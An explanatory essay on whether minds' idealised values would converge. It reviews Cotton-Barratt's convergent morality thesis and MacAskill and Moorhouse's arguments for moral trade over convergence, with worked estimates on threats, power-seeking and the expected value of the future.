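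Cotton-Barratt's convergent morality thesis is that the idealised values of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds approximately coincide, and that they also coincide with what we would end up thinking was good. The second claim matters because a large group of minds might agree on something that we would find worthless even after long reflection.

The terms "fraction" and "approximately" are both vague. There are infinitely many possible minds, so "fraction" means little without a way to weight them. For the long-term future, the natural weighting is how often each kind of mind arises and builds a civilisation. "Approximately" could mean several things. A contributor to the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* suggests an undemanding standard, on which people's idealised values are similar if each person would find most other people's results morally acceptable.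 Two civilisations could meet that standard and still build very different worlds, so it is much weaker than sharing a final goal.

### A claim about minds

Moral realism is a view about whether any moral claims are true, while Cotton-Barratt's thesis is a prediction about what minds would come to want. Minds might agree simply because they are alike. For example, if people raised far apart all found the same few chords restful, we would look for the explanation in their ears and nervous systems.

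Cotton-Barratt therefore calls his thesis something like an empirical analogue of moral realism. Whatever the minds converge on can serve as "the good", and an anti-realist can accept this while remaining an anti-realist. He adds that many of the intuitions that once drew him to realism now draw him to the thesis. Lukas Gloor, who commented on the post and has written a series of essays on anti-realism, goes further and uses "moral realism" to mean a kind of convergence. On his definition, the true morality is what people who want to do the most altruistic thing would agree on under ideal conditions. He thinks the strongest form of this realism is almost certainly false, although he expects some convergence.

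The thesis conflicts with the view that human value is complex, meaning that no short description captures it. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A billion digits of pi look patternless, but a few lines of code can print them. If the thesis is true, our values have a short description too, such as "whatever evolved social minds with a skill for moral reflection would end up wanting". Working out what those minds would want might take a massive amount of computation.

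Cotton-Barratt guesses that evolved social intelligence and moral reflection are both simple, but concedes that either might be complex. Carlsmith's doubts about idealisation are a reason to question the guess about reflection. If we have to specify the order in which a mind receives information and how it should resolve each conflict among its wants, the description of reflection gets longer with every choice. It stays short only if most ways of reflecting lead to the same result.

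### What people learn from reflecting

Cotton-Barratt's main evidence comes from human reflection. We can predict that thinking about moral questions will lead us to answers and arguments that would have persuaded our former selves. He also finds himself more likely to move towards the views of clever people who have thought long and hard about a topic than away from them, especially if they already know every consideration he knows. And if he imagines giving someone control of the universe, he cares mostly about whether they would make a serious effort to work out the right thing and then do it, and less about their present moral views.

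He has these intuitions more strongly about morality than about aesthetics, but less securely than about mathematics, where he better understands why people agree. They are also stronger for people from cultures like his own. For distant cultures, he relies mostly on past philosophers, whose societies differed significantly from ours but also had a lot in common with ours.

He concludes that reflection brings minds closer together in at least one region of the space of possible minds, and that this counts heavily against the idea that what people want is simply arbitrary. If the thesis is still false, he sees two possible explanations. Reflection may stop having this effect somewhere between human minds and alien ones. Or morality may have some parts that a mind can derive and others that it can't, and humanity's choices in the underivable parts may be quite idiosyncratic. He finds the first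 explanation relatively implausible but considers the second a real possibility.

His observations are stronger evidence that reflection changes people's values than that it leads everyone to the same ones. People who start with different values could all make progress by reflecting, and each could be right to trust whoever has gone furthest from a similar starting point, yet they could still end up with different final goals.

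However, present disagreement doesn't prove that people would reach different final goals after reflection. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, the same contributor objects to comparing a Catholic's present ideal world with a utilitarian's. He thinks that Catholicism is false, and that a mind could keep believing it only by avoiding various simple true thoughts. Many believers would reject the example, but a moral outlook that rests on a factual mistake is a poor guide to what its holder would want after reflection.

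### Monkeys, bees and lobsters

Human reflection gives us evidence from only one species. *Should we expect moral convergence?* argues that our final preferences depend heavily on the fact that monkeys, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, developed higher intelligence. Even these animals differ little compared with the whole range of possible preferences. If there is a correct set of preferences, humans would have been remarkably lucky to start close enough to reach it when other animals did not.

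The draft also replies that if rational minds are drawn to moral truth as strongly as to mathematics, their starting points may not matter. Experience might be what draws them. A creature that wants to do the right thing enters a certain state, sees that the state is good and concludes that more of it would be better. But it would have to look for such states. If some unusual form of matter could support experiences a hundred times better than any others, a civilisation that never tried it would miss almost all the value. The draft adds that the moral theory behind this reply is almost certainly wrong.

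A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post drew encouragement from biology, where similar traits have often evolved more than once. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, and bats and toothed whales separately evolved echolocation. The analogy supports convergence on means better than convergence on final goals, because eyes help almost any animal that lives in the light, whatever it uses them to find.

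### Paperclips and staples

Cotton-Barratt illustrates the mixture with two imaginary societies, one whose members value paperclips "deep in their bones" and one whose members value staples just as deeply. Such creatures are possible if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right.

Two societies that valued different kinds of stationery for their own sake, one of them paperclips, would probably both come to forbid stealing, because people who have to guard their wire all day make less of it. They might also develop utilitarian instincts about how to allocate resources. Any society whose members need to work together can arrive at a ban on theft, whatever its goals, but no argument would produce a love of paperclips in someone who started without it. An anthropologist who read only the two legal codes might think the societies shared a morality, but a shortage of steel would reveal that their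 goals differed.

The example therefore shows convergence on instrumental goals, but the thesis is about final goals. For minds to converge on those, either some final goals must also be derivable, or many kinds of mind must start with the same underivable ones.

Human morality might work the same way, with making more humans as the goal instead of making paperclips. Cotton-Barratt thinks that much of it developed as a means of making more humans, because a prosperous society can feed more people and win conflicts with its neighbours. But he doesn't think this goal has lasted. Some couples choose to have no children, and many people who have thought hard about ethics see nothing wrong with that. He compares the old goal to scaffolding that we will eventually take down, and in many cases already have. If this is right, he sees three possibilities.

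| Where human reflection leads, if the old goal was scaffolding | Cotton-Barratt's credence |
|---|---|
| People's idealised values differ significantly, and the agreement we see falls away before the end | 40% |
| Many humans converge, but on something peculiar to humans | 15% |
| Humans converge on something wider, which some alien minds would also reach | 45% |

The group of minds that would converge with us might include only those whose moral intuitions evolved in a social setting, or it might be broader. The companion post *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* says that even evolved social aliens might not converge with us.

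Cotton-Barratt gives the human-only possibility 15% because he thinks it requires a more complicated pattern, in which human minds are especially close to one another compared with other minds. This estimate seems too low. Humans share ancestry, brain structure and a long childhood among other humans, so such closeness would hardly be a coincidence.

### Why the percentages don't subtract

Cotton-Barratt's credence in the thesis as a whole is about 75%, up from 60% when he drafted the post two years earlier, and he says that it feels "non-robust". Subtracting the 45% from this figure would not show how much of it comes from other routes, because the three-way split is conditional on the old goal having been scaffolding and the 75% is not. The 75% also covers an indirect route, in which many minds arrive at a shared aim through acausal cooperation, and he gives no separate figure for that.

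To see how much this matters, suppose for illustration that he is 90% sure about the scaffolding and would give the thesis an even chance if he were wrong about it. To reach 75% overall, he would have to give the thesis about 78% if he were right, because 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.5 is about 0.75. If he were only 60% sure about the scaffolding, he would need about 92%. The indirect route would then have to add 33 points to his 45% in the first case and 47 in the second, which is a lot to rest on mechanisms that he says he does not understand well. Without the indirect route, his 45% and 75% are consistent only if he thinks he is more likely wrong than right about the scaffolding. He offers both figures as rough impressions.

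### What the commenters objected to

One commenter accepted that human beings share some moral assumptions and a method for making progress, but did not think the overlap was strong enough for convergence. Cotton-Barratt can reply that he uses the human evidence only to argue that our wants are not arbitrary. That still leaves a large gap between the human evidence and convergence. Even people who doubt convergence often expect broad agreement that needless suffering is bad and worth preventing when doing so takes few resources. They expect continued disagreement over which beings are conscious, whether unconscious nature matters for its own sake, how to compare populations of different sizes and how much risk to take. A civilisation would have to answer most of these questions before deciding what to do with a galaxy.

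The same commenter suggested that conformity could explain the overlap, in which case we should not expect to agree with societies we have never dealt with. Cotton-Barratt's philosophers of the past are a partial answer, since they could not have been copying us, but we may well have been copying them. Hassan, like Sobel, makes a similar objection to Smith's use of past agreement, and concludes that a realist needs an actual history of how a change such as the decline of slavery happened. *Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests looking in such a history for causes that different societies shared but that worked independently in each. Conformity might one day lead all humans to share one final goal and lead the inhabitants of another planet to share a different one.

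One objection to the indirect route was that compromise is not convergence, since people who all wanted the same thing would have nothing to trade. The reply was that this is right for parties who simply know their own values and make a deal, but that seeing where others have ended up might also influence a party's own reflection. Convergence and trade may therefore not be sharply distinct. For example, two families might start holding a yearly feast to end a feud, and their grandchildren might come to love the feast for its own sake. It would be hard to say whether the grandchildren came to love it through reflection or just habit.

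Cotton-Barratt had proposed giving little weight, in practical decisions, to the possibility that people's idealised values differ significantly. In such a world, he reasoned, even his own future self might want something far from what he would want, so he would have little reason to prefer that self's ideals to those of another reasonable person. Another commenter replied that people's idealised values would probably still reflect their backgrounds and might be partly selfish, or favour their own family or group, and that selfish values would keep a person closer to her future self than to a stranger. Cotton-Barratt largely conceded this. He explained that in some sense he did not really believe in that world and so had not explored it properly, although he gives it a 40% probability.

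He could limit the thesis to what people think is good, leaving aside what they want for themselves. But the thesis would then predict what civilisations do only if their impartial values usually outweigh their self-interested ones.

### Deferring to one's peers

Some people who expect convergence think our descendants could act on a single moral view even if their intuitions never matched. Suppose these descendants are all excellent reasoners, know this about one another and are very humble about their own judgement. One of them feels sure that a small happy population is better than a huge drab one, but learns that most of her peers disagree. She treats her own intuition as very little evidence and defers to an annual survey of everyone's opinions. If everyone does the same, their considered beliefs and actions will agree.

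This sort of deference makes sense for a question like the distance to a star. If a billion competent astronomers get one figure and you get another, yours is probably wrong. Deference makes much less sense if, as many anti-realists think, each person is asking what she herself would want after reflection. Other people's answers are then evidence for her only as far as those people resemble her, and how far they do is the point in dispute. So the argument works best for people who already believe in a moral truth.

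Even for them, the survey might show a split of 60% to 40%. People who deferred to it would then share a set of odds, but would still need to agree on how to act on them. The result would also depend on who took part. A faction that could make copies of itself might change the result, and a civilisation of intelligent bees would hold its own survey. Deference could make the bees and us converge only if we met, or could at least work out each other's results.

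### More than one endpoint

Another forum post, *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards. It predicts that the present turbulent transition, with its many actors and philosophies, will give way to a much more stable and uniform period, partly because of advanced AI. If there were only one endpoint, the transition would affect little except details, just as America would probably be much the same country if it had picked slightly different colours for its flag.

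The post gives two reasons to expect that fewer positions will eventually remain. The first is that some positions fail in practice. The Chinese government has urged the Cuban government to adopt market reforms, and if markets are the right solution to a problem, other solutions to it will probably not last. The second is that some positions are incoherent. The ancient Confucian philosophers Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about whether human nature is good or bad. As the post reads Xunzi, he argues that the Confucian rites exist to lead people away from their base tendencies, so if those tendencies were good, the rites would make people worse. One can therefore coherently hold that people are bad and the rites matter, or that people are good and the rites do not, a view the post loosely labels Taoist. The post treats the other two combinations as fatalism or confusion. A commenter replied that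 these did not seem very incoherent, which seems fair, since good people can still benefit from learning manners.

Better science might settle the dispute about human nature, but someone who prizes self-expression above almost everything would still be unlikely to become a Confucian, and someone who prizes perfection would be unlikely to become a Taoist in the post's sense. Suppose a superintelligent Confucian and Taoist could each examine the world and themselves and decide not to change. If they would also create meaningfully different futures, then reflection has at least two endpoints. In the post's starker example, those who care only about minimising suffering would choose a universe without life, while those who think life's joys outweigh its sorrows would choose one full of happy life. Both views look coherent, and according to the post, probably no argument would persuade every mind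 to give one of them up.

A commenter thought that this overstated the role of moral ideas. He saw what we call progress as mainly adaptation to material circumstances. We are rich enough to do without slavery and may soon be rich enough to do without meat, and different circumstances would have led to countless other endpoints. The reply granted that some progress is like this, but distinguished it from a change in someone's idea of the good. What matters for the deep future is which options people would choose once they had found every useful technology. It would be strange if there were one obvious thing to fill the universe with, even though there may be one best design for a transistor.

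The convergent morality thesis allows for several endpoints of reflection, as long as one of them attracts both us and a non-tiny fraction of other minds. It has a problem if humans would reach different endpoints from one another. The post suggests that American and Chinese society might be heading for the same endpoint while Nazi society would have reached a different one, but it tentatively places us close to the dividing lines. In that case, two thoughtful neighbours could reflect for as long as they liked and one could end up wanting a full universe and the other an empty one, so there would be no single thing that "we" would end up thinking was good.

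## MacAskill and Moorhouse's case against expecting convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought in August 2025, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting people who reflect to converge on the same goals. They doubt that most people will come to share the right goals even under good conditions, and place more hope in bargains between people whose goals still differ.

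MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. This would require most people with power to converge on a correct view of what makes the future good and to be strongly motivated to act on it.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose happiness is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. If a tenth of the powerful discover this and devote themselves to happiness while everyone else builds monuments, the convergence is accurate and motivational but not widespread. If everyone believes that monuments are what matters and eagerly builds them, it is widespread and motivational but not accurate. If everyone agrees that happiness is what matters but builds monuments anyway, it is widespread and accurate but not motivational.

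WAM-convergence is therefore not quite the same as civilisations coming to share final goals. A galaxy full of monument builders would share a final goal, but this would not count as WAM-convergence because the goal is a bad one. An anti-realist can still use the term, taking "accurate" to mean close to what she herself would value after reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also require that people want to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. A woman who gives to the poor because she cares about the poor might carry on even if she learned that something else would do more good, whereas someone with *de dicto* motivation would switch. They require this motivation because they think the best futures are a small target, which people would hit only by coincidence if nobody was aiming at it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts were more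 hopeful, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about.

### The narrow target

In a companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the target is small, meaning that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future is at least half as good as that, and a near-best future, or eutopia, is at least 90% as good.

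A future is "half as good" as a best feasible future if having it for certain is exactly as good as tossing a coin between a best feasible future and extinction. On this scale, extinction is worth 0, a half-as-good future 0.5, and a best feasible future 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. If a mostly great future is as narrow a target as they think, this world might fall well short of it. It would then be better to take a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction than to have common-sense utopia for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

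One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasons is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Its inhabitants might mistreat digital minds, for example, or fill the universe with blissful beings when knowledge and friendship also mattered. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures are worth even half that much.

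The other reason comes from a survey of moral views. They call a view "easygoing" if it holds that many futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if it holds that very few do. Views that are linear in resources are fussy, because they hold that doubling the resources put to the best use doubles the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources also have to go to the right use, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

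Bounded views, on which value has a ceiling, can still be hard to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that the view is approximately linear in practice. If it applies only to what humanity adds, a lot depends on whether goods and bads are counted separately. If they are, further goods can't make up for any bads once the goods reach their ceiling, so even a small share of a vast civilisation's resources spent on bads can do great damage. A view is easygoing only if it subtracts bads from goods before applying a fairly low ceiling, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible.

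MacAskill and Moorhouse may be right about the theory, but many people would surely refuse to risk a common-sense utopia on a 60–40 gamble. Those people have in effect rejected the premise as a description of their own values, and rough agreement might be all the convergence they need. By the premise's strict standard, two civilisations share a goal only if each would regard the other's ideal future as mostly great.

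### Agreement on means

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good and still have different final goals, because these goods are useful for almost any final goal. One might otherwise conclude that humanity has nearly converged already, since people with very different outlooks agree on these goods and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts.

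This agreement would weaken as technology improved, as it would between hedonistic and preference utilitarians. Once everyone was healthy, the hedonists might move people towards a uniform state of bliss in which they hardly had preferences. The two groups could have worked together for centuries, curing diseases and then ending poverty, before they first disagreed about what to do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some of today's agreement may be conformity, as one of Cotton-Barratt's commenters suspected, and that past moral progress may have had causes that won't continue.

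### Reflection as a random walk

Another reason for caution is that people have reflected very little so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Two walkers who start at the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way each goes, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a mathematical version of the comparison. He treats each person's moral view as a point on a plane that moves by Brownian motion, the jittery path of a speck of dust in water. All the points start together and move independently. If σ measures the size of the jitter, the expected distances after time *t* are:

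- from the starting point: σ√(π*t*/2)
- between two views: σ√(π*t*)

The distance between two views is always √2 times the distance from the start. Both distances keep growing, but only with the square root of time, which is slower than the story of the walkers suggests. Walkers who kept to straight courses would be about 16,000 times as far apart after a hundred miles as after 10 metres. If they wandered at random for 16,000 times as long, they would be only about 127 times as far apart.

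The model assumes that views move independently and that nothing pulls them in any particular direction. If people hear the same arguments and respond similarly, part of each step is shared and doesn't move them apart. If the better arguments also pull every view towards one region, the expected distance between views levels off instead of growing for ever. The dispute about convergence is largely about whether such a pull exists. Cotton-Barratt observes that he tends to move towards the views of people who have thought longer, which suggests that it does, at least among people like him. The random walk therefore shows only that views that are close now could later diverge, not that they are likely to.

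Technology could let people change more at each step of reflection. Some might stay biologically human, while others might upload their minds and alter them in many different ways. People might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

### Better advice and greater wealth

Advice from a superintelligence could also bring people's views closer together, since it would clear up factual disputes and expose plain errors of reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to make people far more able to reflect. But advisers can help people with different starting points reach different conclusions, and many people may not want open-ended advice. Politicians, for example, generally pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it.

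People may also decline to act on what they learn. If you suspected that after long ethical reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

Greater wealth is a different reason for hope. People soon run out of ways to benefit from more money, whereas there is nearly always someone else to help. MacAskill writes this as a utility function *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what a person spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on others. The function *f* flattens out as *x* grows, so beyond some point she gains more utility by spending each extra unit on others. With this utility function, even a weakly altruistic person who became a billion times richer would give away nearly all her wealth.

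The argument works only if all of a person's selfish wants have diminishing returns. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to keep collecting galaxies. Zealots for a mistaken ideology could also spend without limit. Also, today's billionaires are not especially generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that this is weak evidence. Billionaires reinvest most of their income and may later give some of it to charity. By MacAskill's rough estimate, giving makes up 20–50% of what billionaires spend.

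### Too alien or too many answers

The main argument against WAM-convergence is a dilemma, with moral realism on one side and anti-realism on the other.

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But the truth may not resemble what they already want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people to find it weird or even alien. Internalists hold that moral beliefs motivate by themselves, so believing that stealing is wrong already makes you less inclined to steal. If internalists are right, people may avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, which allows for Häggström's case of a civilisation that knows what is right and doesn't care.

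This side of the dilemma depends on how strange the truth is. Realists such as Parfit use human intuitions as evidence about morality. If those intuitions are a fair guide, the truth should look at least partly familiar. If not, people may never find the truth, and convergence will then fail before the question of whether they are motivated to act on it arises. Avoiding the truth is also difficult, because people would have to know in advance which arguments to avoid. MacAskill allows that, on strong forms of realism, reflection itself might make people want to do what is best.

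If anti-realism is true, morality is closer to what people want, but people want different things. On the simplest version, one outcome is morally better than another for you if and only if you prefer it, and the preferences of billions of people conflict. A subtler version appeals to each person's idealised values. These might coincide if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts objective morality has little reason to think such a way exists. Without it, people can also differ over which procedure to use, the choice that worried Carlsmith.

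MacAskill and Moorhouse think this leaves too many free parameters, meaning questions that facts and consistency don't settle. Their example is two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so agree that only happiness matters and that more of it is better. The two still have to decide what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Many of the candidates would be experiences nobody has ever had, and human nature gives little guidance about those. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare hoping that it will lead people to the same answer with hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

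Some of these parameters are matters of fact. Once the two utilitarians agree on what they are trying to produce, engineers can tell them which brains produce the most of it. It is harder to settle which experiences are best. Parfit observed that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. One could try to rank experiences by how strongly they attract whoever has them, but people also value hard exercise and sad films, which are partly unpleasant. And if the best experiences are many times better than the rest, a small difference in ranking could make one utilitarian's paradise nearly worthless to the other.

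Anyone who goes beyond classical utilitarianism also has to decide which other goods count and how to trade them off. Even if two people had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, and the questions were independent, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. But a person's answers often reflect a single outlook, so the questions may well not be independent, which would make complete agreement more likely.

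Several commenters told MacAskill and Moorhouse that, after reflection, they expected to want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's goals closer together. MacAskill grants that this is a reason to expect convergence, but doubts that the preference will last once reflection has transformed people. He compares the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. But even a weak preference of this kind would make people more willing to compromise.

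### What trade could achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that compromise is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. It requires only that some people, weighted by their power, come to hold the correct view and want to act on it. They call this partial AM-convergence, dropping the "W" because it need not be widespread. Perhaps one in a million would be enough, or about 8,000 people today. Those people would then bargain with everyone else.

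MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a kind of exchange called moral trade. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both think the world is better for it. The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

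Some views can even share the same resources, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call these views resource-compatible. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each controls half the galaxies. If they work separately, each achieves 50% of what it could have achieved with all the galaxies. If they instead use all the galaxies to create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers such beings 90% as good as its ideal, then each achieves 90%. Advanced technology should make these bargains easier to find and enforce.

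Groups whose views are linear in resources have much less to gain from trade. Suppose Annie and Bob now worship different gods and each wants as many temples as possible. If Annie gives Bob a galaxy, she loses exactly as much as he gains, and no building can honour both gods properly. Either of them could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with the other. So parties whose values look similar may have the least to offer each other. Groups with linear views can still gain by trading if, for example, one cares more about nearby galaxies or is less willing to take risks.

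Altruists might start with an advantage, because few other people today want anything on the scale of galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that, when the bargaining happens, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, for example, altruists would be about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences. If the galaxies were divided equally among people with linear preferences, altruists would have to be at least one in twenty of the whole population to get half the galaxies, and they would all have to agree on how to use them. Great wealth could also give many more people linear preferences once their ordinary wants were satisfied, which is a reason to strike bargains early.

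Trade can fail for political reasons too. If a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. Majorities may also ban what a minority values most, just as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs.

### Threats

The same conditions that make bargaining possible also make extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She can commit to mistreating many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may well think the world would have been better without her.

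MacAskill calculates how the value of the future changes if people carry out such threats. Suppose carrying them out uses 1% of all resources, in the most harmful way possible, and everything else goes to the best use. If bads and goods weigh equally, the value of the future is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of only 0.02. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

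The result depends heavily on the weight. In draft work that takes several moral theories into account, MacAskill puts it at about 4 to 10. The future would still be worth 0.95 at a weight of 4 and 0.89 at a weight of 10. To cancel all its value, threats would have to use 20% of resources at a weight of 4, or about 9% at a weight of 10. So on his estimate, a low rate of executed threats would be bad but not ruinous.

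Bob may also lose most of what he has by giving in, so threats can do great damage even if nobody carries one out. People with the correct moral view may be especially vulnerable, because they are less likely to make threats themselves. The law may not offer much protection, since it is hard to define a threat in a way that everyone would accept. A reader of MacAskill's summary of the essay asked whether threats would fade if realism were true and people became more intelligent. They might not, because Alice could know what is morally right and still threaten Bob if she didn't care about it.

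MacAskill and Moorhouse combine all this to forecast whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. Their forecast depends on which moral view is correct.

| If the correct view is ... | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods first, and doesn't weigh bads very heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods first, and weighs bads heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
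| Bounded, with separate tallies of goods and bads | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, and doesn't weigh bads heavily | Unlikely, unless it is unusually compatible with other views | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Linear, and weighs bads heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats therefore changes the forecast for many bounded views but has little effect on the forecast for linear ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

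### Three scenarios and their stakes

If other people will not come to share your values, it might seem that you should gather as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this conclusion by comparing three possibilities:

1. Almost no beings with different preferences converge, even under good conditions.
2. Humans converge with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally don't converge with humans.
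3. A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less plausible than people commonly suppose that humans would converge while other minds would not. A shared human nature could lead people to roughly similar values, but it is too imprecise to lead them all to exactly the same ones. If something does, it is probably some feature of the world, such as better arguments for the correct view, and that would lead other minds to the same values too. This reasoning assumes that convergence requires exactly the same values. On a looser standard, convergence among humans alone is much more plausible.

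The case against seeking power compares what one person could do in the first and third scenarios. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power. In the scenario without convergence, the future is on course to achieve 10<sup>−8</sup> of the value it would have if you held all the power. That is ten times your share of power, because trade might get you more than your share. If you spend your life seeking power and increase your share a hundredfold, the value rises to 10<sup>−6</sup>.

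In the scenario with broad convergence, you instead work on either the chance that humanity survives this century, which starts at 80%, or the quality of the future if it does, which starts at 10% of the best feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a life's work could raise the chance of survival by more than one part in a hundred thousand, or the quality of the future by more than one part in a million. If those figures are absolute changes, the gains are as follows.

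| Scenario and action | Calculation | Gain in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| No convergence: a hundred times the power | 10<sup>−6</sup> − 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.99 |
| Broad convergence: survival up by 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> × 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Broad convergence: quality up by 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.80 |

The figure for survival is correct, but the figure for quality is slightly too low. It would have to be about 1.24 parts in a million to match the gain from seeking power. The error is minor, and the conclusion depends much more on some of the assumptions.

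One assumption is that a single career can raise the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand. At that rate, 20,000 such careers would remove the entire 20% risk. This seems plausible for someone among the few people working on a neglected danger, but optimistic for most others.

The comparison also doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. If the scenario without convergence were 99 times as likely as broad convergence, a life's work under broad convergence would have to achieve 99 times as much as the power-seeking did. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these two scenarios the more likely ones but don't assign them probabilities.

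The gains in the two scenarios are also on different scales, since one uses your own values and the other uses the values on which minds converge. Adding them up requires a judgement about how much each matters. MacAskill says he cares more about the scenario with broad convergence, because he thinks he is more likely to have cosmic ambitions there, but this may not be true of others.

Finally, the argument applies only to people who are not already powerful, so it gives the least guidance to those whose pursuit of power matters most. A hundredfold increase is a tiny gain for someone with a billionth of all power, but it would give a ruler who has a thousandth a tenth of all power.

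### How much of the value to expect

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would be worth less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. This is an average over possible futures, so it could reflect, for example, a 7% chance of a best feasible future and a 93% chance of something worth almost nothing by comparison. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his short summary of the essay, he says that trade is enough to raise the figure comfortably above 1%, at least if one sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls a big caveat.

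The estimate affects how to weigh survival against improving the future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then have 10% of the best feasible value, removing every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that value. Making the future as good as possible whenever humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But MacAskill thinks progress on improving the future is probably harder, so he ranks the two as about equally important.

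Small percentages can also mislead. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than the present. Its joy and freedom would be just as real as if nothing better had been possible.

### Improving the ship

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to a small and distant island. A reader in the same thread accepted that the island is small but pictured society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the ship will probably miss the island. The reader therefore thought they should try to improve the ship so that it moves reliably into better waters, and accept that it may never reach the best ones, because those who aim only for the island may end up with nothing if they miss it.

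Moorhouse agreed that the metaphor is misleading in some ways. Life on board matters too, the possible futures don't divide neatly into success and failure, and the route may affect how good the result is. He separated two worries. The first is that maximising the chance of a great future might do worse on average than a more modest plan, as when someone concentrates all power in a few hands and hopes that they chose well. He found this fairly plausible, and replied that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for doing the most good on average. The second is that the plan with the best average outcome might be a long shot that usually ends badly. He was sympathetic to this too, and said that the series doesn't claim that the right action is always the one with the highest expected value.

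He hopes that both approaches will recommend similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader replied by recommending Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which describes cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the best destination. For instance, a society that banned digital minds would avoid mistreating them, but on views that count digital minds morally, it would also have given up most of what the future could contain.

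In such a case we have to choose, and neither picture settles how. In practice, though, MacAskill is closer to the reader than the island suggests. His stated priority is to reach "viatopia", his term for a condition in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the ideal future.

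## What surveys of people and tests of language models show

No existing study has observed long reflection. Surveys record what people think after whatever reflection they have done, and tests of language models record which answers the models pick. They can still show whether views converge as circumstances change, and how easily agreement arises without reflection.

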